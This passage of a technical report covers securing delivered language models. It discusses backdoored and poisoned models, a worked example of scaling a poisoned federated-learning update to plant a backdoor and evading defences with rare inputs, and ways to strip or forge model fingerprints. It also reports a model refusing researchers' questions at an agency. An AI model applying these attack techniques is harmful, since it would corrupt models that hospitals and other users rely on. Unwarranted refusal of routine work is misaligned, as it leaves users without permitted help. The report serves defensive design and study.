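These rules work regardless of what the model has read, and they also limit the damage a backdoor can do. ProjectDiscovery's altered model could hand over credentials only because the coding agent had access to them. Microsoft's researchers recommend similar rules for Lazarus: few permissions, an isolated place to run code that the model writes, restricted network traffic, and human approval for powerful actions. These limits matter most for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that, in these agents, poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let attackers run code remotely.

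A mediator cannot check everything it allows. If the poisoned document causes the model to write the wrong dose, the letter goes to the right doctor with that dose in it. The clinician has to catch the error, perhaps with help from a program that compares each dose with the prescription. For a model that controls physical equipment, Microsoft recommends independent approval or an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software does.

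The hospital should run the mediator itself, because the hospital is harmed if the rules are wrong. Keeping the mediator outside the supplier's sealed image also lets the hospital change a rule without a new measurement of the image. The hospital then has to protect the mediator and its passwords from intruders and from the hospital's own administrators.

### Poisoned updates in federated learning

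When the 40 hospitals train an add-on together, any one of them, or an intruder in its network, can try to alter it for all the others. If the other 39 hospitals each send a change of 0.02 for one weight and the attacker wants the average change to be 0.5, the attacker sends 40 × 0.5 − 39 × 0.02 = 19.22. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018) used this kind of scaling in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and found that one participant, chosen for a single round, could make the shared model perform the attacker's task with 100% accuracy.

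Capping the size of each update blocks this crude attack. If the server reduces every change above 0.1 to 0.1, the average becomes (39 × 0.02 + 0.1) / 40 = 0.022. The server could also take the median, which stays at 0.02. Both methods require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the total, which would be 20 instead of the expected 0.8 or so. That might show that something was wrong, but not which hospital was responsible, and an attacker could spread the change over many rounds to avoid detection.

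The hospitals can reduce this conflict in several ways, each with a drawback. They could divide into five groups of eight and reveal only the group totals, so that the server can discard an unusual total, but each update would then be hidden among eight instead of 40. They could have a TEE inspect the updates and release only the total, but they would have to trust the hardware and whoever houses it. Or each hospital could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is below the cap, as Lycklama and colleagues (2023) propose in *RoFL*. The computation these proofs require grows with the number of weights, which is another reason to train a small add-on.

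How much damage realistic attackers can do depends on their numbers and their goal. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that many earlier studies gave the attacker an implausibly large share of the participants. For systems with huge numbers of phones, they considered attackers who control at most about 0.1% of participants, and found that simple defences that need little computation were enough to keep the model accurate. This is reassuring for the phone app, but it may not hold for a group of 40 hospitals, where a single compromised hospital is 2.5% of the participants.

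Their result also concerns attacks that make the model worse in general, which the hospitals would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to rule out. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that capping updates and adding a little noise stopped the backdoors they tried without hurting accuracy. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues then showed in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that an attacker can get past several defences by choosing inputs that honest participants rarely have. In discharge letters, that could mean a drug that only one hospital prescribes.

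The server may be an attacker too. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2026) considers a compromised server that sends out training code which secretly makes the model memorise patients' data. Each hospital should therefore review and sign off the training code before running it, as it would any other program that reads patients' records. For the updates, a size cap with proofs is the best choice for these 40 hospitals, because it keeps the letters private and rules out a single oversized update. Before anyone uses the new add-on, a pharmacist should check the letters it writes involving rare drugs, where a subtler attack would be most likely to hide.

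## Limiting use, updating and withdrawing a delivered model

A hospital with an unaltered copy of a supplier's model can still use it in ways the supplier forbids, keep a version with a known fault, or continue using it after the contract ends. Suppose the contract lets the hospital use the 70-billion-weight model to draft discharge letters but not to decide which patients should go home. If the model ran on the supplier's servers, the supplier could detect and block forbidden questions, close the account, and replace or withdraw the model. When the hospital runs the model itself, the supplier needs another way to do each of these things.

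| Power on the owner's servers | Nearest substitute after delivery | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing queries | Counts or risk scores from the sealed software, or an audit of the customer's logs | The customer, by withholding the scores or editing the logs |
| Live filters | Filters inside the sealed image, and refusals trained into the model | Anyone who can edit the image or the weights, or who finds a wording that passes |
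| Account bans | The customer bans its own users, or the owner refuses keys to a whole machine | The customer's administrators, who can open another account |
| Forced updates | The owner stops renewing keys for the old version | Anyone with a readable copy of the old version |
| Off switch | A key that expires unless the owner renews it | Anyone with a readable copy of the weights |

These substitutes are slower and less precise than the controls on a hosted service. If users find a new way past a hosted service's filters, the supplier can block it within hours. For a model running at 40 hospitals, the supplier has to build a new image and wait for each hospital to accept it. Its key service also authenticates machines rather than clinicians, so the supplier cannot ban one doctor without shutting out the whole server.

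Training is the only one of these limits that is stored in the weights and copied with them, but anyone who can edit the weights can remove it. It also works poorly against a forbidden purpose, because the same prompt can serve different purposes. For example, a clinician may ask which patients on a ward are stable in order to prepare letters or to choose whom to send home.

### What Anthropic could control at the Department of War

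A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, made much of this public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, describes how the Department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners from March 2025.

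Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training, live safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the live safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

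The court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the Department used the model. After deployment, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or read the Department's prompts. A deployed Claude model is static, so an update means training a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not perform or supervise those tests.

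The findings rest on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, and the court did not inspect the systems itself. But the government had a strong reason to contradict that evidence, and it instead backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused,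 and in March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The Department then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The California court set aside one designation, made under section 3252. That law concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

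### The appeals court's contrary judgment

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the more broadly worded Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

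By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. When Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, the court replied that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system might fail to engage (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

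Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) cites two pieces of evidence behind that worry. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a military operation would breach its terms. The California court took a milder view of what appear to be the same events. It described the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as using the commercial model, and said Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the refusals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

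The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the act applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a restriction that the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

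The two courts disagree about the government's motive as well as the law. The D.C. majority found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and its exclusion. Neither court found that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. The majority's point about later versions has some merit, since a customer that wants to stay current must keep accepting models that the owner has trained. The California court observed that the customer can test each version first, and that the government had not explained in the record why testing would be insufficient.

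Testing would probably reveal a new refusal to do routine work, but the experiments with planted backdoors suggest it would be much less likely to reveal a behaviour activated by a secret trigger. Every supplier's model carries that risk, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued that Anthropic differed from other suppliers in whether the Department could trust the company.

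On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests rarely succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most. The D.C. designation remains in force,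 and the California injunction against the other designation is permanent (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

The ruling may create a legal risk for other suppliers that keep some control over the products they deliver. National Law Review argues that, on the majority's logic, the government could designate a software company because the company can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. The court did not decide such a case, and a hospital could not make such a designation. But a supplier that sells to the Department should expect questions about any power it keeps to change or disable its product.

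### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department at about the time the Department broke with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), OpenAI said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and run the safety software itself. It also said that it would not put models on edge devices, where someone might use them in autonomous weapons. OpenAI therefore keeps, at least in part, the first two powers in the table, which are seeing queries and running live filters. In an internal memo that the press obtained and the California court cites, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater".

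Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing how the safety software works on classified systems. Hosting a model in the cloud does not by itself give the owner control, because cloud providers were also involved in deploying Claude Gov and Anthropic still could not see or change anything. An owner that wants cloud-only terms to be effective should therefore specify who administers the servers, who can read the filters' results and who can change the filters. Under these terms, the customer depends on a connection and on the owner's continued goodwill.

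The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it completely, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October 2026. Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to the models. If customers had been running their own copies without expiring keys, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop. Customers might also want their own copies because any government that can give orders to a hosted model's owner can have the model shut off.

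### Keys that expire unless renewed

A lease gives the supplier a slower off switch. A cryptographic key is only a number and cannot expire by itself, so software inside the TEE has to enforce the time limit. With a 24-hour lease, the process could work like this:

1. The hospital's virtual machine passes attestation and receives the model key with permission to use it for 24 hours.
2. Every hour, the machine sends fresh attestation evidence and asks for an extension.
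3. If the supplier still approves of the machine and the model version, it signs a new permission that lasts 24 hours from that moment.
4. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, it refuses. The machine keeps working until its last permission runs out.
5. The software then erases the key and the decrypted weights from memory. The encrypted file on the hospital's disk is useless without a new key.

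A withdrawn model may therefore run for up to 24 hours, and an outage of that length stops the model even at a hospital that has done nothing wrong. Because the machine renews every hour, it always has at least 23 hours left when a connection fails. If it waited until the last minute to renew, an outage of a few minutes could stop it.

| Lease | Renewal | Longest run after withdrawal | Outage it always survives | Possible use |
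|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour | 55 minutes | A model that could do serious harm quickly |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | The hospital |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days | A remote clinic with a poor connection |
| 180 days | Every 30 days, by courier | 180 days | 150 days | A ship |

A longer lease lets the model keep running through longer outages but makes the supplier's off switch slower. For discharge letters, 24 hours is a reasonable choice because most faults in a letter-writing model do not need a faster response. If a fault is dangerous, the supplier can telephone the hospital, which has its own off switch and will usually want to use it.

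The greater danger is a failure at the supplier, which would stop the model at all 40 hospitals within an hour of each other. The supplier's backup site for key release therefore has to handle renewals too. The hospitals may also want an independent company to hold a signed emergency extension of, say, seven days, which would help if the supplier went bankrupt. But a hospital that obtained the extension improperly could run a withdrawn model for an extra week.

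An administrator may try to extend the lease by changing the time, since a virtual machine normally gets its clock from the host. The software should measure time with a protected counter in the processor where one exists. It can also limit the number of answers under each permission. If the hospital normally needs 150 drafts a day, a limit of 300 leaves room for a busy day and makes slowing the clock much less useful to the administrator. The permission should exist only in protected memory, because an administrator could restore an old copy of anything saved on disk.

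Hourly renewals also mean that the hospital cannot stop leaks by closing the virtual machine's outside connection after start-up. But renewal messages need not be secret, so the hospital's gateway can read each request before passing it on. The request can be a short, signed message in a fixed format, and the reply can be a signed date. This leaves little room to hide a patient's record, although a malicious program could still hide a few bits in the random-looking parts of a signature.

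These controls work only if the weights have stayed inside the TEE. If the hospital has already extracted them, its copy will keep working even if the supplier refuses to renew the lease, which affects only the machine on which the hospital was still following the rules.

### Sites without a connection

A machine on a ship or an isolated military network cannot contact the supplier every hour to renew its lease. The supplier can give it a longer lease and send renewals on a disk, or renew the lease by telephone. For a telephone renewal, the machine displays a random code, an operator reads it out, and the supplier replies with a second code. Software on the machine checks that the reply matches the first code, then extends the lease. This needs no data connection, but it gives the supplier much less evidence about the machine's state than full attestation would.

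The on-board security module that lets the ship restart the model at sea must also store the lease's end date where an administrator cannot reset it, because the crew has months alone with the device. The supplier cannot withdraw a faulty model until the ship makes contact or the lease ends. If a 180-day delay is unacceptable, the supplier should withhold the model or send a weaker one that could do less harm.

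Some customers will refuse any expiry date. A navy might reasonably fear that its supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, would let the lease lapse during a war. A model delivered without a lease is a permanent copy, and the supplier should decide which model to deliver and what to charge on that basis.

### Updates and recall

Leases can also force updates. When the supplier releases a corrected model, it can announce that it will stop renewing leases on the old one after, for example, 30 days. It then raises the minimum version in its release policy, so a hospital cannot go back to the faulty model by restoring an old image. Without a lease, the hospital can keep using the old version indefinitely as long as it does not restart the machine.

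Each hospital needs time to test the new model, because an update that corrects one fault may introduce another, and a model that writes better letters in general may do worse on one ward's rare conditions. The supplier should start with two or three hospitals, compare the new letters with the old ones, and keep the old version approved until the other hospitals have finished testing. It should withdraw the old version sooner only if its fault is more dangerous than having no model.

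Removing a model that other systems depend on takes longer than switching it off. The Department of War allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, although it had described them as an urgent risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors to identify where they use Anthropic's products, including indirectly, because they may have to report and end those uses. A hospital should keep a similar list from the start, naming every program that calls the model and what staff will do if the model stops.

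Models on phones are harder to update or withdraw. The supplier can make the app check for a newer version before it starts, but a user can remove that check, just like a licence check. The supplier can reliably withdraw only the parts that run on its own servers. If the supplier finds that the 1.5 GB model recommends a dangerous dose, it has to publish an update and warn patients directly, because some of them will keep the old version.

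### Contract, audit and liability

The contract has to cover everything the software cannot enforce, starting with the permitted uses. Permitting "clinical purposes" is too vague if the supplier wants to rule out discharge decisions. The contract should also say how the hospital can get an exception. According to the Department in the California case, Anthropic's leadership said officials would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to its two prohibitions. The Department presented this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Whatever Anthropic intended, a customer will be reluctant to depend on a phone call in an emergency. It is better to define the exceptions in advance and require the hospital to report afterwards when it uses one.

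An audit clause can help the supplier find a breach if the records are hard to falsify. The hospital can edit its ordinary logs, but the sealed software can include a signed count of answers in each renewal request. If the hospital discharges 50 patients a day and the model produces 250 answers a day, someone may be using it for other work, or clinicians may be asking for many redrafts. The auditor can then check a sample of questions at the hospital, under its confidentiality rules, without sending any to the supplier.

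To deter a forbidden use, damages have to reflect the chance of discovery. If the use saves the hospital $200,000 and the supplier has a 10% chance of discovering it, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the damages are above $200,000 / 0.1 = $2 million. The hospital may refuse to agree to such a sum, and a court may reduce it if it looks like a punishment. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% lowers the necessary amount to $400,000, so a good audit clause may be more useful than a large penalty.

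The contract can also encourage updates by making the supplier liable for harm from an approved version, and the hospital liable for harm from a withdrawn version it keeps using past the deadline. In return, the supplier should pay for the disruption if it stops the model without an agreed reason. The hospital should insist that an unpaid invoice is not an agreed reason, since the supplier can sue for the money without stopping the letters.

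When the contract ends, the supplier should ask the hospital for a signed statement that it has deleted the model. The statement cannot prove deletion, but it may help in court. The supplier will still have to trace a leaked copy to the hospital that lost it, and a contract with that hospital does not bind anyone else who downloads the file.

How many of these terms stay in the contract depends on each side's bargaining power. A small hospital will probably accept the supplier's terms, while a government can choose another supplier, change the law or invoke powers that override the contract. Anthropic's prohibitions remained in its contract throughout the dispute, and the Department responded by no longer buying from the company.

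## Recognising and tracing a leaked copy

If the 70-billion-weight model leaks from one of the 40 hospitals, the supplier may first hear about it from strangers online. This has happened to both Meta and the French company Mistral.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In early 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to approved researchers. Someone then posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to each other. The file was easy to identify because the poster named it and Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

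The leaker also left a clue to their identity. In an interview transcript from March 2023, the independent researcher shawwn recalls finding a working download link among the torrent's files, the one Meta had sent to the leaker. shawwn guessed that Meta could look up the link in its records. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* places the leaker's identifier in the model itself, but shawwn's account, which traces the clue to Meta's delivery system, is more reliable because shawwn used the link.

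Identifying the leaker would not have undone the leak. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it, and 90 minutes later shawwn had a complete copy online elsewhere. Meta also sent takedown requests, and a GitHub repository named in one of them went offline, but a torrent has no central server that can receive such a request.

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that users suspected it was Mistral's because it expected prompts in Mistral's format and performed unusually well. Both were weak evidence, partly because anyone can copy a prompt format. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2.

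Mensch did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether it had identified the customer. Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, so it might have found the source without a watermark. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, anonymous users wondered whether compression had removed the mark, but none knew. Mensch's only request to the poster was to consider attribution. Mistral seemed to have no plans to get the file taken down, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

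No comparable leak of a company's secret weights seems to have been confirmed in 2025 or 2026, although other things have leaked. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records that Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) covered a report that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. This would give them the model's answers but not its weights. Anthropic had limited the model to 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive, pointed out that thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

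In *numbat*, an anonymous user called burner22 makes the unverified claim to be publishing an unfinished Anthropic model of about 14 trillion weights. As evidence, burner22 offers a codename that was already public from the Claude Code leak, and file sizes and number formats that are consistent with each other. Files of the right format filled with random numbers would be just as consistent. Anthropic could settle the matter by comparing the weights with its own, but outsiders cannot. Trying the model is also a security risk, because loading it as burner22 suggests runs custom code from the upload on the user's machine.

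### Marks in the weights

When the supplier finds a suspicious model, it needs to know whether the model is its own and, if so, which hospital's copy it is. A fingerprint is a secret trait that the supplier can test for to establish one or both. To identify which hospital's copy leaked, the supplier has to make each copy slightly different before delivery.

It could do this by changing the weights directly. Suppose it picks 10,000 weights and draws up a secret list of plus and minus signs for each hospital, one sign per weight. It adds 0.001 to a weight in that hospital's copy where the sign is plus, and subtracts 0.001 where it is minus. To test a leaked file, the supplier does the following:

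1. Subtract the original, unmarked weights from the leaked ones.
2. Multiply each difference by the sign on one hospital's list.
3. Average the 10,000 results, and repeat with the other 39 lists.

The right list gives an average of 0.001 and the others give roughly zero. If a thief has fine-tuned the copy and changed each weight at random by about 0.01, averaging over 10,000 weights cancels most of that noise. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.01 / √10,000 = 0.0001, a tenth of the mark.

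Marking every copy separately complicates the attestation. Each hospital's file has its own digest, so the signed result of a clinical test on the unmarked model no longer matches the file on any hospital's server. The supplier could put the mark in a small add-on and leave the 70 GB file the same for everyone, but a thief could then remove the mark by discarding the add-on. For the phone app, individual marks are impractical if the app store sends every patient the same file. A shared mark can show that a rival has copied the model, but not which patient extracted it.

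### Secret prompts

The test above requires the leaked weights. If the thief only offers the model through a chat service, the supplier can use secret prompts instead. Before delivery, the supplier trains the model to give particular answers to questions that nobody would otherwise ask, and later asks the suspect service those questions.

Suppose there are 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each expected answer. The probability of exactly *k* matches is C(20, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 20. For eight matches this is 125,970 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 0.886, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Higher counts add very little, so an unrelated model gets eight or more matches about once in 10¹¹ tests.

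This holds only if the prompts are independent. If the expected answer to all 20 is the same odd word, and one unrelated model in a hundred happens to give that word in response to any confusing question, the chance of a false match is 1%. The supplier should choose varied answers and try the prompts on many unrelated models first.

The threshold also affects how many real copies the supplier catches. If each trained answer has a 60% chance of surviving fine-tuning, a stolen copy gives eight or more matches 98% of the time. If the chance is 30%, this falls to 23%. Lowering the threshold to five would catch 76% of those copies, but an unrelated model would then pass about once in 730,000 tests. That error rate is low enough for testing one suspect, but a supplier that scanned a million models on Hugging Face would expect one or two false matches.

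To trace a copy, the supplier can give each of the 40 hospitals its own 20 prompts and ask the suspect model all 800. It can ask fewer questions by encoding the hospital's number in the answers. Six yes-or-no digits are enough, since 2⁶ = 64, and the supplier can spread each digit over several questions to identify the hospital even if a few answers are wrong. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses this kind of error correction in a system called SIMPRINT. SIMPRINT's questions offer a choice of answers with different meanings, so the exact wording of the reply doesn't matter.

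### Traits that come from training

A model also has recognisable traits that nobody added deliberately. Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain in the trained model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models were trained independently.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. For every unit in one model, the test finds the unit in the other with the most similar weights. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairs between unrelated models are jumbled. Even with five units, a perfect match happens by chance only once in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 tries.

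Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu descends from Llama 2, with a probability of coincidence too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses the two sets of weights many models store for each unit. A thief apparently has to shuffle both sets in the same way or the model stops working, so the test pairs the two models' units using each set in turn and checks whether the pairings agree. It still identified a model after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 main blocks of units from scratch, and it did not match two models that had the same design and training data but different random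 starts. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee about false matches, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs were as expected.

These tests could mislead the hospital supplier because its model began as a public one, and any other model fine-tuned from the same public model would also appear related. Miqu's descent from Llama 2 fits Mensch's account but does not by itself show that Mistral made it. The supplier has to subtract the public weights from both its own weights and the suspect's, then compare the differences. If the public weights are (2.1, 0.9), the supplier's are (2, 1) and the suspect's are (2.01, 1.02), the differences are (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.09, 0.12). They point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Another company's fine-tuned weights of (2.2, 1) would leave a difference of (0.1, 0.1), which has a similarity of zero to the supplier's.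 The same pattern across millions of weights, unlike this match between two, would prove that the suspect came from the supplier's model.

| Kind of fingerprint | What the tester needs | Can it tell one hospital's copy from another's? | How a thief can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | The suspect's weights | Yes | Shuffle the units, or average several copies |
| Secret prompts | Only its answers | Yes, with different prompts or answers for each copy | Filter strange questions or answers |
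| Traits from training | Usually its weights | No | Distil the model into a new one |

### Watermarks in text

A watermark in generated text serves a different purpose from one in a model, because it helps identify which service wrote the text. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes watermarks in datasets, models and the content that models generate. In a common form of text watermark, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token, then picks more often from one half. An unmarked 500-token letter would have about 250 tokens in the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11. If a letter has 300, the marked service very probably wrote it.

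Watermarking a model's output helps a reader find out where a text came from, but it does little to show who holds the weights. This is because the program that picks the tokens usually adds the watermark, and a thief can run the weights with a different program.

### How well fingerprints survive

A thief may change the model to hide its origin or to make it more useful. Fine-tuning seems to damage fingerprints the least. *SELF* (2025), which computes a fingerprint from the weights, still found a model close to its original after fine-tuning so heavy that the model worked badly. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates a fingerprint's weights from a text description, most marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions and on conversations between patients and doctors.

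Compression weakens some fingerprinting methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several fingerprints based on a model's existing traits, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Its own method still scored close to 1 after fine-tuning. After pruning, which removes some of the weights, one older weight-based measure lost almost all its similarity and another stayed below 0.58. Storing the weights with fewer bits does less damage, and the marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* still worked afterwards.

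Merging the weights of two or more models can dilute a mark. SIMPRINT's fingerprint remained fully verifiable after merging, while the fingerprints of several rival methods disappeared.

The highest overall recognition rate comes from *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which trains a model to behave in a characteristic way on one subject. It tested three marked models under 19 conditions, including deliberate attacks, and recognised them in all 57 cases. It also made no false matches on three unmarked models, but three is far too few to rely on. A test that falsely matched 63% of unmarked models would still make no false matches in a sample of three about 5% of the time.

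The methods differ most clearly on distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because its weights start from new random values, so their tests are not meant to detect one. A fingerprint in the model's behaviour, however, can pass to the distilled model. *The Shape of Ownership* found that this may happen even if the thief never asks a secret question, as long as some of the thief's questions touch on the marked subject. If the supplier marked the model's behaviour on discharge letters, a thief who wanted a copy that writes them could hardly avoid that subject.

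Most of these rates come from the methods' inventors, who used different models and thresholds, so the rates do not show which method is best. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) makes results easier to compare by using a shared benchmark, LeafBench, whose 149 models include fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of seven originals. The methods may still fail against a thief who knows how they work. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that attacks designed for particular schemes can completely bypass most of them.

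### Customers who compare their copies

Two hospitals that have both extracted their weights can weaken the marks by averaging the two files. The mark disappears wherever one copy has +0.001 and the other −0.001, but stays wherever the signs agree. Each hospital's test now gives 0.0005 instead of 0.001, which is still five times the noise in the earlier example, so the supplier can identify both. If all 40 hospitals averaged their copies, each mark would fall to 0.000025, too small to distinguish from the noise. The supplier can prepare for this by marking more weights. With 100 million marked weights, the noise falls to 0.000001, and even the average of 40 copies would reveal every participant. This assumes that the hospitals only average their copies and don't try a more sophisticated attack.

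Secret prompts have a similar weakness. The two hospitals could run both copies behind one service and return an answer only when the copies agree. If the supplier had trained a secret prompt into only one copy, the two copies would answer it differently, and the service would withhold the answer that identifies that copy.

The supplier can fix this by giving the hospitals overlapping sets of prompts. It writes 40 prompts and trains each into a random half of the hospitals' copies. Any two hospitals then have about ten prompts in common, and their joint service still gives the trained answers to those. An innocent hospital has all ten with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the chance that any of the other 38 also has all ten is only about 4%. Larger groups share fewer prompts, so tracing them requires a longer list. The merging experiments mixed a marked model with other models,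 not with a second copy that has its own mark, so they do not settle how well this would work.

### False claims of ownership

A fingerprint is useful in a dispute only if other people cannot invent one. Someone could ask the supplier's model 20 strange questions, write down the answers and present them as a secret fingerprint, which the model would match perfectly.

*iSeal* (2025) makes its fingerprint depend on a secret key, so that a thief cannot find and remove the fingerprint and an impostor cannot claim the model by guessing. It tested the defence against guessing with only three keys, very few for a security claim, since a real impostor could try far more. Suppose a hash function uses the owner's key to pick each of 20 expected answers from a list of 100. An impostor who has recorded the model's replies can try keys on their own computer until eight answers match, which would be too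 unlikely to be a coincidence if they had tried only one key. This takes about 10¹¹ attempts, which a graphics processor can make in minutes.

A dated commitment closes this gap. Before delivering any copy, the supplier computes a digest of its key, questions and expected answers, and deposits the digest with a notary or in a public log. In a dispute, the supplier reveals the originals, and anyone can check them against the digest. An impostor who had no access to the model on that date could not have known how the model would answer.

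A hospital that has extracted the weights could still train its own fingerprint into them and claim to be the owner. Its copy would then contain both fingerprints, and only the supplier could produce an earlier version without the other's, unless the hospital had managed to remove the supplier's fingerprint.

### What a match is worth

A match shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. The hospital may have been careless, or a hacker or a single employee may have stolen the copy. The hospital can point out that the supplier had all 40 marked copies and could have lost one itself. The supplier can answer this by having an outside company apply the marks, encrypt each copy for its hospital and keep no readable version.

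With that evidence the supplier can invoke its contract with the hospital, send takedown requests to websites and stop issuing keys to the hospital's machine. Hospitals that know their copies are marked also have a reason to guard them better, so the supplier should tell them about the marks but keep the details secret. It should use only some of the prompts in any one test, because a thief who runs the suspect service can log every prompt and filter it out afterwards.

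The test also requires the supplier to find a suspected copy. The supplier cannot query a copy that someone runs privately, and identifying a public copy as a match does not disable the versions people have downloaded.
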